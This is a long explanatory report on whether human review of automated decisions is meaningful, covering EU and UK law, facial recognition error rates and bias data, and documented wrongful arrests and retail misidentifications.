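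The appeal may settle the factual question of whether a human approved the permanent deactivations. The other points are weaker. A chance to dispute a suspension provides human intervention only after the decision, so it is not evidence that a human took part in making it. The figure of 126 drivers covers only one of the years in question and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, during which drivers also lost their income from Uber. The fine depends more on Uber's revenue than on the number of drivers. PPC Land calculates that it equals about 1.85 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half of the 4 percent maximum.

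If the fine survives the appeal, leaving humans out of such decisions will be very expensive. But the fine doesn't establish how much a human has to do, and the cheapest way for companies to avoid a similar one would be to have an employee click "confirm" on every deactivation. A regulator would then need to examine records and interview staff to prove that the employees weren't really reviewing the decisions. The French case didn't require that proof, and the drivers still waited about six years between their first complaint in 2020 and the fine.

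The law could also become more favorable to Uber if the EU adopts the looser contract exception in the Digital Omnibus. A platform could then argue that its contract with drivers makes automatic suspensions necessary.

### What remains when a human did decide

Even if the loan officer or hiring manager really did make the decision, people can still ask for a copy of their data and have errors corrected, because those rights under the GDPR do not depend on automation. They may also have a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

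Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes many systems for hiring, education, essential services and law enforcement. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*). The right still applies when a human makes the decision, because the article does not require the decision to be solely automated. But the article does not require anyone to reconsider the decision or hear the person's side.

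An explanation can still help someone who wants a review. If a bank had to explain that its employee saw only a score and refused every applicant below a cutoff, a refused applicant would have good grounds to argue that the decision was solely automated. The right to contest it would then apply.

It is less clear whether anybody can use Article 86 yet. It formally applies, because the AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. However, the EU amended the act in July 2026 and postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. The rules that classify systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement as high-risk will apply only from December 2, 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A company could argue that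 until then, no system in those areas is legally high-risk, so it has nothing to explain. An applicant could answer that legislators postponed companies' obligations but not this right. Both readings seem possible, and a court may have to choose between them.

In the UK, a person can also challenge a public authority's decision in court. Public law already requires an authority to ask itself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information it needs to answer it. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty should apply when an official relies on AI. The duty comes from a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council had dropped a plan to abolish its selective grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with the plan. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, partly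 because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. He lost the case because he had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

In Huq's view, an official who relies on an AI recommendation should look into both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. The more the official relies on the system, the more they need to know about it. For example, a benefits officer who stops someone's payments mainly because of a fraud score ought to know how often the score is wrong. Unlike Article 22C, this duty still applies when a human makes the decision, because it concerns how well informed that human was.

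The duty is not very strict, however. Courts let authorities choose what to investigate and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether that standard is sufficient for AI and has suggested closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because a system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision once an official depends on it. Huq's argument is convincing if the authority never asked about reliability. But if it read the vendor's test results and believed them, a court could easily decide that it had done enough, and Craig's closer scrutiny would make a difference.

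The duty also doesn't apply to private companies such as shops and banks. Someone who wins such a case against a public authority will often get a new decision from the same authority, which may reach the same conclusion after asking better questions.

### A face match that an officer confirms

The leading British case on police facial recognition is Bridges v South Wales Police. The force used cameras to compare the faces of people in public places with watchlists, and an officer reviewed each possible match before anyone acted on it. Ed Bridges, a privacy campaigner, won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, the court ruled that the legal framework was insufficient, the force's data protection assessment was deficient, and the force had not met its duty to consider the effects on equality. But the court also found that the interference with privacy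 would have been proportionate with a proper legal basis.

The force had relied on the officers' checks as a safeguard against bias in the software. The judges accepted that the checks were important, but said the force still had to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. They pointed out that people also make mistakes, especially when they identify strangers, and that criminal courts routinely warn juries about this. The court did not have to decide whether the rules on automated decisions still apply to a match once an officer has confirmed it.

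Suppose a camera like those in South Wales alerts police to a possible match between a passer-by and someone on a watchlist. An officer compares the two faces on a phone for a few seconds, accepts the match and arrests the passer-by. The force could easily satisfy the criteria on timing and authority, because the officer looked at the match before the arrest and was free to ignore it. The force would have more trouble with the criterion on information, because an officer who has only the two images has little information beyond what the software used. The Dutch authority would ask whether that officer could have obtained more.

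The answer would probably depend on what the officer does next. If the officer asks for identification, listens to the person's explanation and then decides, the decision is clearly human, even if it turns out to be wrong. If the officer arrests the person simply because the software found a match, the decision is human in name only. The force might record both as "match confirmed by officer", and the arrested person would have trouble proving which had happened.

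That person could also argue, based on SCHUFA, that the match itself is the automated decision if officers draw strongly on matches when they decide whom to arrest. The Court of Justice was interpreting the GDPR, not the Law Enforcement Directive, but the two rules are worded similarly enough for a court to extend the reasoning. A judge might object that a credit score usually settles a loan application, while an arrest also requires legal grounds that an officer has to assess. Even if the argument succeeded, a British force could still withhold the safeguards to protect an investigation.

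The same tests would probably not have helped Robert Williams, even if he had been arrested in Europe. The Michigan analyst passed over eight faces that the software had ranked higher, so it would be hard to argue that she confirmed its output. The detective relied heavily on the match, but by then the match was the analyst's opinion. A court could therefore find that humans had been meaningfully involved and that Williams had no right to human intervention, even though none of them had heard his side before the arrest.

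## How often does facial recognition point to the wrong person?

A human check matters more when more of the software's matches are wrong. An officer who approves every match will rarely harm anybody if nearly all of them are right, but if most are wrong, innocent people depend on the officer to reject them. Police use both kinds of system. Live cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist and use a strict threshold, while a database search compares one picture, often a poor one from a crime scene, with millions of stored faces.

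### A search of ten million faces

Suppose police search 10 million stored faces for a match to a picture of a burglar. The software has a one in a million chance of wrongly matching the picture to any one stranger, so we would expect it to return about ten innocent people. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance that the burglar is in the database and, if he is, a 90 percent chance that the software finds him. The expected number of true matches is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. We would therefore expect 0.45 of every 10.45 matches, or about 4 percent, to be correct.

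These figures are illustrative, and so are the variations in the table.

| Search | Expected wrong matches | Expected true matches | Chance that a given name is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 0.45 | 4% |
| Stricter threshold: false match chance of 1 in 10 million, burglar found 80% of the time if present | 1 | 0.40 | 29% |
| Smaller database: 1 million faces, 20% chance that the burglar is among them | 1 | 0.18 | 15% |
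| Blurred picture: false match chance of 1 in 100,000, burglar found 60% of the time if present | 100 | 0.30 | 0.3% |

In the original example, a match is almost certainly wrong, even though the software wrongly matches only one stranger in a million. A detective who hears that error rate could easily conclude that a match is almost certainly right. The 4 percent is an average, though, and the name with the highest score is more likely to be right than the tenth.

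Live cameras need a far stricter threshold than this, because they run a new search for every passer-by. With a watchlist of 18,000 people and the same one-in-a-million chance, about one passer-by in 56 would set off a false alert. If a camera scans 15,000 faces in a day, roughly 270 people would set off false alerts.

### London's live cameras

London's actual numbers are much lower. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) logs the force's use of live facial recognition from January 6 to October 16. Its rows add up to 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces and 2,878 alerts, of which officers confirmed 17 as false. That is 0.6 percent of all alerts, or one false alert for roughly every 270,000 faces. The software compared each face with a watchlist of about 18,000, so it made around one false alert in five billion comparisons.

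The force lists another 49 alerts as true but unconfirmed, which presumably means officers never established who the person was. Even if all 49 were false, almost 98 percent of the alerts would have been right. Some alerts in a few rows are unclassified, but too few to change the result much.

The Met calculates its false alert rate as a share of the faces scanned. This fairly measures the risk to someone walking past, but not how far an officer should trust an alert. In Cricklewood on August 3, the cameras scanned 3,500 faces and produced six alerts, one of them false. The log lists the false alert rate as 0.028 percent, but about 17 percent of the alerts were false.

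The share of alerts that are false also depends on how many wanted people walk by. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. That is a lower error rate per face than the Met's. But when few people on the watchlist pass the camera, a single false match can make up a large share of the alerts.

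In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, defends live cameras by citing more than 2,100 arrests, and 12 false alerts from over three million faces in the previous year. According to the South West Londoner, the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025. On this evidence, false alerts from live cameras in London are now very rare. Their number can still grow, though. The Federation of American Scientists points out that police and businesses may use a system more widely as it becomes more accurate.

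Critics reply that the remaining errors do not affect all groups equally. In the year to September 2025 the Met counted ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

How convincing that is depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of those people were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people out of ten about 5 percent of the time. If a quarter were, that would happen less than once in 2,000 times. A watchlist with many Black people on it could also cause an imbalance, even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. Ten cases cannot separate these explanations, so the Met's figures do not establish whether the system is fair or biased.

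The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras after finding possible accuracy and bias risks. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) presents a Green Party politician's argument that the Met's cameras disproportionately affect Black and brown communities. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, objects that scanning three million people is mass surveillance, an objection that would apply even if the software never made a mistake.

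### What the American tests measure

Most of the evidence on database searches comes from laboratory tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known ones, in which companies submit their algorithms and NIST tries them on photographs the companies have not seen.

The best algorithms make few errors in tests. The Federation reports on 2025 tests that searched for one mugshot among 1.6 million others. At a threshold that produced a wrong match in about one search in 300, the best algorithm missed the right person in about one search in 2,000. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, reports that it came first in most of the scenarios in NIST's August 2026 results, including a search of 12 million identities. It also says that its errors on visa and border photos fell by more than 40 percent from its 2025 submission.

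Mugshots are easy to match, however. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warned that its low error rates came from "mostly excellent" photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. The best mugshot algorithm missed about 18 times as many people when matching kiosk pictures with visa photos, the Federation says. Kiosk pictures are still much better than most security footage.

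The one in 300 figure also depends on a threshold. NIST assumes that investigative searches don't use one, so a search for someone who is not in the database returns only wrong faces, as with Michigan's candidate lists.

False matches are also much more common for some groups than for others. NIST measures this by comparing pairs of good photographs of different people. The Federation reports that, across ten leading algorithms, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. With the top algorithm, the rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 but about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

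The exact ratios are uncertain because some groups are small, photo quality can differ between countries, and mislabeled photos can look like false matches. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that racial groups differ in practice by a factor of about 1.5. His estimate comes from inside the industry, but it shows how much the ratios may depend on the photos and the algorithm.

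### The UK's police database

The UK has published unusually detailed results for a system its police use every day. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photos. The pictures they search with come from sources such as security cameras, phones, doorbells and social media.

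The government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the database's algorithm, supplied by the company Cognitec. According to the laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 images, most of them real custody photos. The volunteer had another photo in the database in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, so any match in those had to be wrong.

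Without a threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results when the laboratory applied thresholds. The first row gives the share of searches that found a person who was in the database. The other rows give the share of searches for an absent person that returned at least one wrong face.

| | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
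|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person found | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Wrong face returned, all searches | 0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, about one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody else, compared with about one in 1,000 for a white woman. The figure for Black women comes from only 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Younger people also had more false matches than those over 41. At 0.90 there were no false matches for any group, but the algorithm missed 8 percent of the people it should have found, and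 13 percent of the Black people among them.

A false match from a live camera harms the passer-by, but one from a database search harms someone whose photo the police already hold and who may never have been near the crime. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person being searched for, so a search for a Black woman mainly puts other Black women at risk.

The laboratory also estimated which groups would appear as wrong matches if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9 percent of the wrong top matches, although they account for about 1 percent of the arrests in the data it used. Their share would probably be lower in the real database, because the test database held equal numbers of each group. The laboratory notes that whom the police search for can affect the balance between groups more than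 the algorithm does.

The Home Office does not give the threshold that police use. It says that at that threshold the algorithm finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches, which in the laboratory's test would mean a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. It also says that some groups are more likely to appear wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances", a phrase that understates the results in the 0.80 column.

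The Home Office says the safeguard is that a trained operator and an investigating officer look at every potential match and seek corroboration before they act. The laboratory did not test how well these people catch errors. The Home Office has also bought a new algorithm that it says can run without significant differences between groups, and it planned to start testing it with police in early 2026. It has asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the current algorithm.

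The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the bias in the technology, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards. The ICO has since audited five forces and found that they complied with data protection rules less well in database searches than with live cameras, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Most of the public argument, however, is about live cameras.

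### From a test score to a wrong lead

We cannot tell from these tests what share of the leads in real investigations is wrong. The laboratory knew which volunteers were in its database, and it calculated the two error rates from separate sets of searches. Detectives do not know whether the person they want is in their database, and if that person is not, any lead the search produces is wrong.

Even when the algorithm is equally accurate, its results are less likely to include the right person if fewer of the people police search for are in the database. Based on the laboratory's results at 0.80, if half of those people are in the database, about 97 percent of the searches that return any faces will find the right person. If only one in 100 is there, 10,000 searches will find the right person 99 times and return only wrong faces about 267 times, so only 27 percent of the searches that return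 faces will find the right person.

The real database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test. If wrong matches increase in proportion, a threshold of 0.80 would return an average of about three wrong faces per search for the test's balanced mix of people. The average would be lower for the people police usually search for, since most of them are white men. This rough estimate assumes good photographs. The volunteers' pictures had about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas the Shinola still had 20 at most. Test scores from good photos are weak evidence of how well the system handles pictures like that one, and the laboratory notes that police may need a different threshold for them.

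An analyst then reviews the software's candidates and can reject all the wrong ones or pick one of them, so the share of wrong leads depends on the reviewer as well as the software.

To measure that share, police would have to record every search, which candidate they pursued and whether that person was the offender. The Met can do something similar with live alerts because an officer can usually check the person's identity on the spot within minutes. After a database search, the answer may take months, and if the detective drops a lead, nobody may find out whether it was wrong. Journalists and lawyers have documented wrongful arrests, but these include only the cases that came to light, and nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many leads police followed.

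## What happened to people who were wrongly matched?

Lawsuits and court records show how some wrongful arrests based on face matches happened. In each one, the software found a resemblance, and several people then had a chance to reject the match. Police dispute some of the details, many of which come from the arrested people's lawsuits.

### Two arrests in Detroit

The analyst who picked Robert Williams from Michigan's candidate list was a trained image examiner, and in 2023 she explained her choice under oath. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes her saying she "loved" his facial hair growth pattern and the thickness of his cheeks.

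Detroit police could have sought better evidence. A Shinola salesperson had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds. According to the ACLU's complaint, the detective tried to show the photos to store employees, but Shinola did not want to make them appear in court, so he turned to the contractor, who had only watched the footage. Police also suspected the thief of robbing other stores, and they had a license plate from those thefts that was not connected to Williams.

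The detective's warrant request did not mention the license plate or the failed attempts to reach a real eyewitness. It also left out that the matching photo came from an expired license and that the contractor had not seen the theft. The magistrate therefore read about a computer match and a contractor who seemed to have witnessed the theft.

Less than a month after the magistrate approved the warrant, Detroit police stopped allowing face searches for nonviolent thefts. The warrant stayed active, and officers used it to arrest Williams more than three months later. He cleared himself by holding the still next to his face, and the city eventually paid him $300,000.

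Porcha Woodruff's case went through even more checks. In January 2023, a Detroit man reported that he had spent part of the day with a woman he did not know and that an armed man had then stolen his car. Gas station footage showed a woman returning his phone the next day. Detective LaShauntia Oliver requested a face search using a still from that footage, in which a hat hid the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline.

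In *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2025), Judge Judith Levy reconstructed what followed. The search returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them down to Woodruff, an analyst reviewed the choice, and a manager confirmed it. Levy found no evidence of how the investigator had ruled out the other 72.

The victim then picked Woodruff's photo, an eight-year-old mugshot, from a line-up. He said he recognized her from the hours they had spent together. A captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved the arrest warrant.

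Police already had information that could have made them doubt the match. Woodruff's criminal record listed a tattoo on her arm, and Oliver had seen none on the woman in the footage. Officers had also caught a man driving the stolen car. He called the woman "Trinidad" and said they were Facebook friends. Searching his Facebook friends for her would have given police a lead that did not depend on the still.

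Officers arrested Woodruff on February 16, when she was eight months pregnant. As soon as Oliver saw Woodruff at the detention center, she knew this was not the woman in the footage. A superior told Oliver not to question Woodruff for long, and Oliver believed she could not disregard a valid warrant. She phoned the prosecutor's office but reached no one, then told the magistrate at Woodruff's first hearing that police had the wrong person. The magistrate said that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant, and released Woodruff on bond.

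Woodruff spent about 10 hours in custody, according to Michigan Public (2025), then went straight to the hospital with contractions. The charges against her remained until March 7. Oliver had spotted the error at a glance but lacked the authority to correct it. The ICO expects anyone who reviews a decision to have that authority.

Woodruff sued Oliver and lost in August 2025. Judge Levy called the arrest troubling but assessed the warrant by what Oliver had written in her request. Oliver could not have concealed the pregnancy, because she had not known about it. Woodruff's lawyer argued that a 15-minute drive to the house would have revealed it, but cited no applicable law that required Oliver to make the trip.

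### Why a witness confirms the wrong face

In a photo line-up, the witness sees a suspect among several other people, called fillers. An innocent person whom police suspect because of a phone record probably looks no more like the offender than the fillers do, so the witness is unlikely to pick him by mistake. But a face search selects people because they look like the offender, so an innocent suspect found that way may well resemble the offender more than anyone else in the line-up.

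Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness errors, told The Washington Post that police may effectively "trick" a witness this way. "Of course they're going to pick him," he said.

Suppose that a suspect has a 10 percent chance of being guilty and that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time.

| How police found the suspect | Chance that the witness picks an innocent suspect | Chance that a suspect the witness picks is guilty |
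|---|---|---|
| Phone record | 5% | 57% |
| Face search | 40% | 14% |

The witness's choice is strong new evidence in the first row but adds very little in the second, where an innocent suspect would often have been picked too. A detective who treats the two alike will be far too confident. So will a magistrate who reads that a computer and a witness both identified the suspect and counts this as two separate pieces of evidence, when both come from the same resemblance.

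A witness's choice can still be useful evidence, because someone who spent hours with the offender may remember a detail that a grainy image does not show. But the man who wrongly accused Woodruff said he had spent hours with the real suspect.

After her arrest, Detroit's police chief acknowledged that police can taint a line-up "by presenting a person who looks most like the suspect", according to the ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*. The department still defended the software and blamed the way officers had handled the line-up, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. Officers chose to hold that line-up, but it was so misleading because of the software's search. Detroit police have since stopped seeking warrants based only on a face match and a line-up.

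### A witness who could not remember

Police in Missouri made the same mistake and then pushed the witness toward their suspect. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis and left him with a brain injury. Months later, transit detective Matthew Shute ran a still from a bus camera against a database of more than 250,000 mugshots. A hood and a surgical mask hid much of the attacker's face.

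The Washington Post reports that the software returned several names anyway, and that Shute built a case against one of the people named, 29-year-old Christopher Gatlin. The city's policy called such results "nonscientific" and warned officers not to base any decision on them alone.

In August 2021, three officers took six photos to the guard, who told them he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's photo in the discard pile and pointed to another man. The officers did not immediately accept his choice, and the guard brought Gatlin's photo back, unsure which of the two men was the attacker. One officer told him to think about the attacker's complexion and to picture both men in a stocking cap. The guard then chose Gatlin, and the officer replied "Okay!" and had him sign the photo.

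Police had no other evidence against Gatlin. They wrote in their complaint that he "has been identified", but did not explain how. He owned a truck, rarely took the train and had no apparent tie to the station. But officers did not come for him until eight months after the attack, and by then he couldn't be sure where he had been that day. Delay makes it harder for an innocent person to supply the facts a human reviewer needs.

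Gatlin could not pay a $75,000 bond and spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. His lawyer did not know the line-up had been recorded until an officer mentioned it during questioning for the case. The judge, who might otherwise have seen only a signed photo, watched the recording in February 2024 and immediately excluded the identification. At the same hearing, Gatlin's lawyer asked Shute whether he thought this was a reliable way to identify a suspect, and he answered, "I do not." Prosecutors dropped the charges in March.

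### Arrests far from the crime

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, went to jail over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. In April and May 2025, a woman there had used a fake US Army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars. Police in neighboring West Fargo searched for the woman with Clearview AI, which compares faces with more than 60 billion images from websites and social media, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. West Fargo police sent Lipps's name to Fargo as a potential suspect.

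Lipps alleges that West Fargo ran the search on the photo from the fake ID, not on the security footage. That search could at best identify the person in the ID photo, who might not be the woman who carried the card. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), Lipps also alleges in her lawsuit that West Fargo police thought the result too weak to support charges by itself. She alleges that Fargo detective Lucas Heck went ahead although he knew she lived in Tennessee, and that he did not disclose where the searched photo came from. Lipps also says that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the footage, according to A&E.

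Heck apparently did not need a witness. In *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, Lipps's lawyer told FOX 9 that an officer looked at Lipps's social media, decided she was a sufficient match and obtained a warrant. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was babysitting.

Lipps was in custody from July 14 to December 24, 2025, according to dates that Fargo police gave FOX 9. That is 163 days, or a little over five months, of which she spent 108 in Tennessee and 55 in North Dakota. News reports, including Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026), often say she spent six months in jail.

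Accounts also differ on how much of that time the match caused. Fargo police say officers in Tennessee arrested Lipps for a probation violation, and that it is unclear whether she was serving time for it or waiting for extradition. Lipps says the jail booked her as a fugitive wanted in North Dakota. According to FindLaw, the long wait involved her attempt to contest extradition.

The 55 days in North Dakota are harder to explain. Lipps first appeared in court there on October 31, but police say the detective did not know she was in the state until December 5. Officers then needed her lawyer's permission to interview her and got it on December 19. Her lawyers produced bank records that placed her more than 1,200 miles from the crime, and the charges were dropped by December 23. The records could have cleared her in July if anyone had asked for them. By the time she got out, she had lost her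 home, her car and her dog.

Fargo police initially denied wrongdoing. Dave Zibolski, then police chief, said detectives had taken further steps "independent of AI" to identify her. He also pointed out that prosecutors had requested the warrant and a judge had found probable cause. That defense is weak if, as Lipps alleges, the detective withheld the limits of the match from the prosecutors and the judge. Zibolski told reporters he would not have allowed his own department to use West Fargo's software, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026).

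In March 2026, Zibolski admitted that the investigation contained errors. Ratanpal reports that Zibolski apologized to the community but not to Lipps, because the case was still open. Prosecutors had dismissed the charges but can file them again. Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million in September, and the city has asked a federal judge to throw out the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

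Robert Dillon's distance from the scene was also evidence in his favor. In 2024, police arrested him for allegedly trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home in southwest Florida. His June 2026 lawsuit alleges that police ran poor security images through a statewide face search system and received "a 93% match" (ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026)). People can easily mistake such a figure for a 93 percent chance of guilt.

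Dillon told the arresting officer that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. He says they argued for 20 minutes, while the officer insisted that the man in the picture was Dillon. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but it took Dillon almost a year to get the arrest removed from his record. CBS News gives his first name as Richard and the year as 2023, while the ACLU, which represents him, uses Robert and August 2024.

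The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the search system, says the claim that it failed to train officers is "patently false". It also says that results are "never 'matches'" and that only the Jacksonville Beach officer could be liable for treating one as grounds for arrest. The Michigan State Police made a similar point about Williams, saying that they rely on investigators to corroborate every lead. This division of work is reasonable, but it protects nobody if the investigator assumes that the analyst has already checked the lead.

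Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, who is not related to Robert Williams, spent six months in jail because several agencies passed along one unverified match. Somebody on an email list for police and private investigators ran a face search on a picture from a bank fraud in Maryland and sent back her name. A bank investigator told police in one county that facial recognition had identified her. According to Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, the investigator told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" the thief as a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives there could easily have thought they had a separate identification. Williams had never been to Maryland, and social media posts from Oklahoma supported her alibi.

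### When the person is standing there

With a live camera, officers can question the person within seconds of the match. Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with an anti-knife-crime group, was passing London Bridge station in February 2024 when a Metropolitan Police camera wrongly matched him to someone on its watchlist. By his account, officers demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him. They let him go after 20 to 30 minutes, once he had shown them a copy of his passport.

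Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met in the High Court. They argued that its policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The court ruled against them in April 2026. Ojo calls the decision disappointing in *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*. The case was about the policy, so the ruling does not mean that the officers handled Thompson's match well.

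His stop was still far shorter than any of the American detentions, mostly because he was there to answer. Lipps waited 158 days for an interview. But being present helps people only if the officer is willing to believe them. In April 2026, a camera system at a train station in St. Petersburg, Russia, mistook a rock singer for a wanted Ukrainian journalist. Ojo reports that an officer checked the singer's stubble and hair for signs of a disguise. Because he suspected a disguise, the officer could dismiss even a visible difference between the singer and the journalist. Police eventually released the singer.

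### Shops

Store staff act on matches with less training than police and without asking a judge. The best-documented case is Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, took action against the company in December 2023.

According to the FTC, Rite Aid built a database of tens of thousands of suspected shoplifters and troublemakers, using many poor-quality pictures from security cameras and employees' phones. The software alerted employees on their phones when it matched a shopper to someone in the database. The software produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed shoppers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police. In one store, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

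In one five-day period, Rite Aid's system sent more than 900 alerts about a single stored picture, in over 130 stores. No shopper could have visited them all, but employees saw only the alerts in their own stores, where they may have looked plausible. Someone tracking the alerts at headquarters could have noticed the problem immediately, and the FTC faulted Rite Aid for failing to monitor the system's accuracy.

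Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years. The company said it disagreed with the allegations, which concerned a pilot program, run in a limited number of stores, that it had ended more than three years earlier.

British shoppers have had similar experiences with Facewatch, a company that alerts stores when someone on its watchlist comes in. In 2025, staff at two Home Bargains stores in Manchester told Danielle Horan to leave. She later learned she was on the list for supposedly stealing about £10 worth of toilet paper, which she had paid for. The software had recognized her correctly, so an employee who compared her face with the stored photo would only have confirmed the alert. The accusation was false, and she needed somebody to check whether she had paid.

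Early in 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in south London told Warren Rajah to leave after a Facewatch alert. Sainsbury's said the technology had worked and its staff had approached the wrong person. Rajah was not in Facewatch's database, but he had to send the company a copy of his passport to confirm this.

### How common is this?

In April 2026, the ACLU counted 14 people whom US police had wrongfully arrested because of false face matches. Yu and Wessler list them by name. Other totals differ, partly because people counted at different times. The ACLU knew of seven cases in 2024, and it added Kimberlee Williams almost five years after her arrest. More past arrests will probably come to light.

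The totals also depend on what counts as a wrong match. In January 2025, The Washington Post counted eight wrongful arrests, including that of Jason Vernau, whom the ACLU does not list. Vernau spent three days in jail over a fraudulent $36,000 check. A Miami bank had sent police the wrong clip, from when he was there to cash a legitimate $1,500 check. The software identified him correctly, so a better algorithm would not have helped him, just as it would not have helped Horan.

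Some cases remain allegations. The ACLU's 2024 article mentions a lawsuit by Harvey Murphy, whom Houston police arrested, but he is not among the 14. The 14 also include no one arrested by police in Kentucky, where a judge let a wrongful arrest suit proceed in November 2026.

The Post also looked beyond the known victims, identifying 75 police departments that use facial recognition. Forty of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests, but 17 of those gave too little detail to judge whether officers had looked for corroboration. Fifteen of the other 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most of these cases, the officers broke their own department's rules. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

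That is strong evidence that officers in many departments skip the investigation the safeguard depends on. A department counted toward the 15 if it made even one arrest without independent corroboration, so the figure does not show that 15 in 23 arrests were wrong, or that most arrests in those departments lacked evidence. Some of the people arrested were guilty. In Florence, Kentucky, police made four such arrests, and one of the four people pleaded guilty to theft. The local prosecutor defended the practice, saying officers should be able to use common sense. The 23 departments also may not be typical, since others kept poorer records or refused to share them.

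Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* concludes from the investigation that police are usually at fault, not the software. The case files partly support this. In the Post's eight cases, police failed to check alibis in six and ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three, according to Lazzaro (2025), in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased*. Police can corroborate matches, as federal investigators did with phone location data and social media posts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. But without a facial recognition search, Detroit police would have had no reason to put Robert Williams in a line-up, so better police work and fewer false matches would both help.

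These cases are good evidence of how checks fail. A reviewer compares the same two faces again, or a detective leaves the doubts out of a warrant request, and nobody asks where the suspect was. The cases are a poor guide to how often this happens, because when an analyst rejects a wrong face or a detective drops a lead after one phone call, the innocent person never hears about it and has nothing to sue over. Wrong arrests can stay hidden too, because police often do not tell defendants that a face search led to their arrest.

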